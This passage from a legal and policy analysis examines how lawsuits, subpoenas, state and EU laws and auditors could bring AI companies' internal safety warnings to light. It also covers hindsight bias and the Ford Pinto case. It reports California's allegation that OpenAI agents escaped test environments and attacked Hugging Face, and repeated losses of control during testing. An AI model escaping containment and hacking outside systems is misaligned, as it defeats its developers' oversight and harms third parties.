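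California's suit of November 2026 also compares what OpenAI promised with what it knew, but the people at risk are outsiders who may never have used ChatGPT. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and close monitoring, yet in July hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also quotes current and former employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control," but this is a general prediction, not a report of a flaw in the test environment. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack. Those signs would be stronger evidence of what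 the company knew if records show that somebody noticed them. In October, OpenAI's spokesperson replied to the earlier suits by saying the company would continue to share details of cases in which its AI misbehaved.

### Demands for documents before a lawsuit

Most of these suits concern people who have already been hurt. Officials could use several other legal powers to uncover a warning earlier, though these powers cover different harms.

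| Power | Harm covered | Would a regulator see an internal objection? |
|---|---|---|
| State subpoenas | Harm to ordinary users | Yes, if the demand covers it and the company complies |
| FTC orders of 2025 | Harm to users of companion chatbots, especially children | Possibly, but the public might not |
| California's SB 243 | Harm to users of companion chatbots | Not from the required reports |
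| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Sometimes, if an employee reports it |
| EU AI Act | Both kinds | If officials ask for it or an employee reports it |
| White House commitments | Unclear | An outside auditor might see it |

State investigators can demand a company's internal records before deciding whether to sue, which makes their powers among the strongest. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). New York and California lead the investigation, which covers OpenAI's safeguards, its efforts to keep users engaged and its handling of conversations with minors, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively,"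 Fortune reported.

States that wait for these records may bring better-supported cases than Florida, which sued 11 days before the subpoena. But companies can resist. California complains in its suit over the agents that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A subpoena for documents about "safety" may also miss a tester's comment on Slack that a model's tone felt off. Investigators would do better to ask for the results and comments from every check before a named release, and the messages in which managers decided to go ahead.

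The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has a similar power. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It asked how the companies test for harm before release and monitor it afterwards, which could have revealed internal objections. But a company could answer by describing its tests without mentioning anyone who disagreed with the results.

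The inquiry's outcome is unclear. The FTC generally keeps companies' individual answers confidential, and Florida's complaint, filed almost nine months after the orders, uses nothing from them. A similar FTC inquiry into social media and video companies took almost four years, from the orders in December 2020 to the report in September 2024. On that schedule, a report on chatbots would come out in 2029, long after companies had replaced the ones it described.

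### Companion chatbot laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, addresses the harms in the families' lawsuits. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but excludes tools used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT may be covered even if OpenAI argues that it is mainly a productivity tool, because people also use it for companionship and its memory helps it sustain a relationship.

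The law bars operators from offering a companion chatbot unless they have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users in crisis to help. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

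From July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on their procedures and on how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. The referral count is hard to interpret because a high number could mean that the chatbot is good at detecting distress, that many of its users are in crisis, or that it keeps repeating the same advice to one person. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, and those replies would look like a working safeguard in such a report. Operators do not have to report whether a tester thought the safeguard was inadequate.

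A narrower New York law, in effect since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users periodically that they are not talking to a person. A bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2025 would ban AI companions for minors. These laws set useful minimum standards, but none of the requirements described here would make a company tell the state that its staff opposed a release.

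### Whistleblowers and incident reports

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, comes much closer to dealing with internal warnings. It protects certain employees at developers of the most powerful models when they report dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously inside the company and must tell them how it is responding. They must also pass the reports to their officers and directors at least every quarter.

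That last rule could help plaintiffs who seek punitive damages, because directors who had received a report could hardly deny knowing about the danger. But the law covers only dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving something like a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. If a chatbot encouraged 1,000 people to harm themselves in separate conversations, those would probably not count as a single incident.

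The special protection also covers only employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. It would probably not help a member of OpenAI's Model Behavior team who thought an update was too flattering. That employee might be better protected by California's general whistleblower law, which covers people who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of any state or federal law. The states' suits make this law more useful, because an employee who knows that a company's claims about teen safety contradict its own test results can reasonably believe that the company is deceiving consumers.

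SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. The law's definition of these incidents leaves gaps, even for agents. If an agent escapes and hacks another company, the developer may not have to report it unless someone is injured, the damage is enormous, or the agent deceived its developer in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. These gaps help explain why California needed subpoenas to learn about OpenAI's incidents.

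The European Union's AI Act sets a much lower threshold for reporting. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models offered in the EU must report serious incidents. One person's death or serious harm to one person's health counts if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly, so a suicide could qualify. But the company is the first to judge whether its system led to the harm, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the deaths in the American lawsuits. The Act also bans systems that use manipulation or exploit a person's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban could cover some companion chatbots, but regulators would have to show that the chatbot did more than act friendly.

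European officials can demand documents from these developers and, since August 2026, fine them for refusing. EU whistleblower protection now covers people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the European Commission has an online channel for such reports. A tester's objection could therefore reach a regulator before anyone was hurt. But the tester would need to recognise the problem as a possible breach of the law, and most doubts about a model's tone don't look like one at the time.

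### Outside auditors

The newest measure in the United States is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire their auditors before the standards are set.

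Those standards will determine whether the audits protect ordinary users. An auditor who examines only defences against hacking and biological weapons would have no reason to read a tester's complaint about sycophancy. Character.AI is not among the six companies, even though its chatbots have been central to some of the most serious cases.

An auditor could compare the testers' recommendations with the decision to release, which no regulator now does routinely. For each launch, the auditor would need to see the original test results and comments, speak to testers without their managers present, and learn who made the decision and why. The companies would also have to let the auditor report unresolved objections to a regulator, since otherwise their leaders could overrule the auditor's warnings as they can those of their own staff.

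## What an internal warning proves, and whether using it in court discourages testing

Most internal warnings in the chatbot cases became public because something had gone wrong. If a tester objects to a launch and nobody gets hurt, no family sues, and the objection stays in the company's files. Outsiders can learn that staff objected before some harmful launches, but not how often they objected before harmless ones. Hastie and Viscusi's *What Juries Can't Do Well* describes a similar problem in accident trials. The jury sees a single case in which someone took too few precautions and harm followed, but none of the cases that turned out differently.

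### How much a warning should count

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes 100 launches and 10 of them seriously harm users. Staff object before 8 of the 10 harmful launches and 36 of the 90 harmless ones. A reporter who investigated only the harmful launches would find that staff had objected to 80 percent of them, which sounds damning. But staff objected to 44 launches in all, and only 8 of those, or 18 percent, were harmful. A manager who hears an objection should therefore raise the estimated chance of harm from 10 percent to 18 percent.

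The answer depends heavily on how often staff object to harmless launches, which is the number outsiders don't have.

| Objections to harmless launches | Chance of harm after an objection |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 47% |
| 4 in 10 | 18% |
| 7 in 10 | 11% |

Even a modest warning can make it careless to go ahead. American courts often describe reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under it, a company should take a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. Suppose the harm would cost $100 million and a delay costing $15 million would prevent it. If a warning raises the estimated probability of harm from 10 to 18 percent, the expected loss rises from $10 million to $18 million, which is more than the delay would cost.

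A warning is stronger evidence when the remedy was easy to adopt. Meta's employees asked for a switch that would let parents turn the chatbots off, which would have been a small burden compared with the harm the employees feared.

A warning is also stronger evidence if it names a specific harm, because vague unease is common and accurate predictions are rare. If staff predicted the particular harm before 3 of the 10 harmful launches and only 3 of the 90 harmless ones, half of those predictions would come true. A measured rate is also useful because a company that runs the same test on every model has a record of how its harmless launches scored, so a court can see whether the bad result was unusual. Lawyers could get a similar record of testers' opinions by asking in discovery for the objections to every launch over two years, instead of only the one in dispute.

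None of this affects whether the company had heard of the danger. A warning proves that it had, however many other warnings it received.

### Judging a warning after the harm

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested how knowing the outcome changes the way people judge a precaution. In the study, 76 Stanford students watched a half-hour presentation about a city that had built a drawbridge. A bridge operator for the winter would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so hiring the operator was worthwhile if the annual chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10 percent. Some students acted as planners deciding whether to hire the operator. Others acted as jurors after a flood had damaged a bakery, and had to judge the city's decision by what the city knew when it made it.

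Only 24 percent of the planners wanted the operator, but 57 percent of the jurors held the city liable for not hiring one. The judge warned half of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but this made almost no difference.

The evidence in every version of the experiment included an internal warning. A civil engineer from the city's disaster commission presented a memo that listed flooding among the bridge's hazards and recommended considering an operator for the winter. The head of the commission called the engineer overzealous. After reading the memo, most of the planners thought a flood was too unlikely to justify acting, while most of the jurors thought the city should have acted. The experiment can't show how much the memo influenced the jurors, because everyone saw it. The student participants also decided alone, and the jurors got no instruction about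 the plaintiff's burden of proof.

Hastie and Viscusi found a similar gap in a case about an unsafe railway line. Among 277 mock jurors, 33 percent of those deciding before an accident ruled against the railroad, compared with 67 percent of those deciding afterwards. Among 95 state judges, the figures were 15 and 25 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. In a fuller report on the jurors, Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999) found that it made no difference whether the accident caused $240,000 or $24 million in damage. Exxon, which was then fighting a huge punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, paid for part of Hastie and Viscusi's research. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, argues that the findings don't justify changing the jury's role. One weakness is that the first group decided whether the line should reopen and the second whether to punish its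 owner, and people may be more willing to do one than the other.

Hindsight also biases judges. Oeberst and Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal case but told only some of them the outcome, according to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. The judges who knew the outcome thought the harm was more foreseeable and found negligence more often.

Later research mostly supports the legal findings. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people and found that a harmful outcome made the harm seem more likely in advance and the person responsible seem more negligent. The 1975 experiment that started this field has replicated less consistently, and FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two recent failures.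 Hindsight probably does make juries harsher, but the gap between 24 and 57 percent is not a reliable estimate of how much.

Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, considers a jury instruction a promising remedy, although the one in the drawbridge experiment failed. Kneer and Skoczeń had the most success when an expert told people how likely the harm had been before it happened. A company's own test results could help in the same way if an expert explained how they relate to ordinary use.

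Some of what looks like bias is sound reasoning. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, treats an outcome as possible evidence of how risky a decision was. If a bridge floods in its first winter, people should raise their estimate of the flood risk. Similarly, if many users have the same kind of crisis with one version of a chatbot, that is some evidence that the version was dangerous, but not that managers knew it was dangerous before the release.

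### The argument that lawsuits discourage testing

A company that expects a jury to see its test results may test less, write less down, or have lawyers run the tests in the hope of keeping the results secret. If so, using internal warnings in court could leave users less safe.

There is evidence that juries punish companies for studying risks. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) gave almost 500 people eligible for jury duty different versions of a car accident case. They awarded punitive damages more often when the company had systematically weighed the risk against the cost of reducing it. They also imposed larger penalties when the company's analysis placed a higher value on human life, apparently because they used that figure as a starting point. Viscusi opens with a real case from 1999, in which a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages,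 partly because the company had analysed fire risks and the cost of design changes. The trial judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

But these companies had put a price on people's lives. Jurors may find that offensive without objecting to a test of how often a chatbot mishandles a suicidal user. The experiment also measured only jurors' reactions, so it doesn't show whether companies respond by testing less.

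The most direct evidence about companies comes from Meta, and it is disputed. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate subcommittee that the company had restricted research on children's safety in virtual reality. They and other staff alleged that Meta's lawyers began screening, editing and sometimes blocking such studies after a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research in 2021. Meta rejected the allegations and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. Those approvals don't rule out interference, because lawyers could have approved a study and still removed the awkward questions. If the researchers are right, Meta responded to exposure by controlling what its staff could learn, though the leak seems to have prompted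 this more than a lawsuit did.

Other companies have kept publishing bad results. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that, in simulated conversations, a new model broke the company's self-harm rules about three times as often as the previous one, even though dozens of families were suing OpenAI.

### Why ignorance can cost more

Not testing gives a company only limited legal protection. Ignorance of a danger helps most against punitive damages. It is no defence to strict liability, and a company can be negligent for failing to run a test that a careful company would have run.

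Skipping tests also leads to more accidents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has a 10 percent chance of releasing a product that will cost it $100 million in damages, an expected loss of $10 million. It can spend $1 million on tests, but if harm occurs anyway, the test records will raise the damages to $150 million.

- **The tests catch 6 in 10 dangers, and the company fixes them.** The chance of harm falls to 4 percent, and the expected cost is $1 million + 4% × $150 million = $7 million. Testing pays.
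- **The tests catch only 2 in 10.** The chance of harm falls to 8 percent, and the expected cost is $1 million + 8% × $150 million = $13 million. The company saves money by not testing.

The argument that using warnings in court discourages testing is therefore strongest for new tests that don't yet work well. Early tests for emotional dependence were probably like this, and they will only improve if companies keep running them. When a test does work, the company's best protection is to fix the problems the test finds.

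### What the Ford Pinto case shows

Ford found a danger in the Pinto and didn't fix it. Crash tests during the car's development had shown that an impact at 20 miles an hour would damage the fuel tank, according to Quimbee's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*. A 1972 Pinto later stalled on a freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind, according to the appeal court's opinion in Justia's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned.

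The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, says jurors chose that figure because it exceeded the $124 million Ford had made on the Pinto. The trial judge reduced the award to $3.5 million.

The "Pinto memo", which many people remember the case for, was about rollovers in American cars generally, according to WardsAuto's summary of the law professor Gary Schwartz's 1991 findings. Ford wrote it for regulators, who themselves put a value on human life, and it did not discuss rear-end crashes or lawsuits. Hastie and Viscusi date the memo to 1973, so it can't have influenced the design of a 1972 car. Schwartz was challenging the popular story that Ford calculated in the memo that letting people burn was cheaper than making an $11 repair. MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* repeats the claim that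 Ford rejected the repair on the basis of such an analysis.

The court's opinion does discuss a more relevant document, a 1971 report recommending that Ford put off protecting its fuel tanks for two years to save $20.9 million. Executives who believe the popular story may conclude that writing down a cost-benefit analysis ruined Ford. The crash tests and the decision to delay were much better evidence against the company.

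Ford could not have hidden the weakness by skipping the tests, because the plaintiffs' experts could have crashed a Pinto themselves. Chatbot companies are in a similar position. Outsiders have tested GPT-4o and its successors on conversations about suicide and delusions, and a jury could hear those results even if the company had run no tests of its own.

### Sending test results to the lawyers

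Ford later tried to bring in its lawyers sooner. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that before Ford introduced the Bronco II, a sport utility vehicle prone to rolling over, its legal department took the unprecedented step of collecting documents on how the vehicle handled.

A company's claim to privilege over a test is strongest if its lawyers commissioned the test because they expected a lawsuit. It can't easily say that about the routine checks it runs on every model. A company also generally can't rely on favourable test results in court while refusing to show the other side the tests. OpenAI argues that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing, so it will probably have to produce those tests.

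Hiding documents can hurt a company more directly. In 2003 a Mississippi judge threw out a verdict in Ford's favour because the company had not handed over thousands of pages until the trial began. The judge called this a "willful and blatant" violation and ordered Ford to pay more than $200,000 of the plaintiffs' expenses. Ford appealed.

The greater danger is to users, because engineers who need a lawyer's permission to see or discuss a bad result will be slower to fix the product.

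### Whether a later repair can prove fault

American law already stops one kind of safety work from being used to prove fault. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. Harvard Wiki's *Locking the Barn Door* explains that the rule's drafters wanted to avoid discouraging people from making things safer.

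A court may still admit the measure for another purpose, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*. For example, if OpenAI claimed that it could not have built parental controls before 2025, a plaintiff could cite the controls it introduced that September to show they were feasible.

The rule covers only changes made after the injury at issue in the lawsuit, according to the drafters' notes in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010). OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update about two weeks after Adam Raine died, so the rule could keep evidence of the withdrawal out of a case like his. It could not do so in a case like Alice Carrier's, because she died more than two months after the withdrawal.

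Federal courts disagree about whether the rule covers only measures taken in response to the injury. In *Limiting Limited Liability*, McQuillan (2022) contrasts two decisions. In *Chlopek v. Federal Insurance Co.* (2007), an appeals court excluded evidence of a new warning label on a medical device and held that the maker's motive was irrelevant. In the *Davol* litigation over hernia mesh, a trial judge required a causal connection between the injury and the measure, because otherwise the rule would cover any improvement made years later for any reason. McQuillan prefers the *Davol* approach, which makes particular sense for chatbots because companies update them constantly. Under the *Chlopek* reading, OpenAI could exclude evidence of almost any later update that happened to reduce the risk.

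California's rule protects manufacturers less. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that the rule does not apply to strict liability claims. The court reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of a repair from a jury. If Judge Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a product, plaintiffs in the coordinated cases could use OpenAI's later safeguards to argue that the earlier design was defective.

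A public post-mortem falls partly outside these rules. Several federal courts have treated an investigation as separate from the repair that follows it, although others have excluded investigations too. A judge who drew that line could let jurors read OpenAI's admission that releasing the April 2025 update was a mistake, while removing its promises of new tests. Texas goes further under *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence*, which allows a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect to be used as proof of the defect. A public blog post may not count as such a notice, but a company's lawyers would still have reason to keep the post vague.

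### How the law could protect testing

Legislators could respond by shielding tests from lawsuits, requiring them or letting people report problems in confidence.

| Approach | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour, which limits a company's liability if it tests | Removes the penalty for looking | A company could find a danger, release the product and escape punishment |
| Required tests | Companies gain nothing by staying ignorant | Companies may train models to pass the test while missing other harms |
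| Confidential reporting | Companies can learn from one another's near misses | Families may never hear of a known danger |

A broad safe harbour would be a mistake because it would have protected Ford's crash tests, the best evidence that the company knew its car was dangerous. Federal judges have been sceptical of similar requests. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an appeals court refused to keep a shipping company's routine safety reviews secret, partly because the risk of being sued already gives companies a strong reason to conduct them. A narrower version could bar punitive damages based on a test result if the company had fixed the problem, or told users about it, before anyone got hurt.

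In AI policy, "safe harbour" can also mean protection for independent researchers, who risk losing their accounts or being sued when they test a company's model without permission. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed this in 2024. The protection would produce more evidence without excusing the company from anything.

Car makers cannot avoid crash tests, because regulators set the standards their cars must meet. Regulators could similarly require companies to test chatbots in long conversations with simulated users in crisis and file the results before release. Courts would then have scores for harmless launches as well as harmful ones, which would largely solve the problem of missing comparisons. Regulators would have to change the conversations regularly so that companies could not train their chatbots on them.

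Aviation offers a model for reporting problems that no test covers. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe mistakes and dangerous situations, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. A pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar system for chatbots could collect cases in which a safeguard failed but the user wasn't harmed. Testers could also use it to report unease about a launch, which would build the record of false alarms that outsiders now lack.

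Federal law also bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an aviation accident in a suit for damages, although they can use its investigators' factual reports. The same rule for chatbots would let an independent board explain a failure candidly, while families could still obtain the test results and messages and question the people who wrote them.
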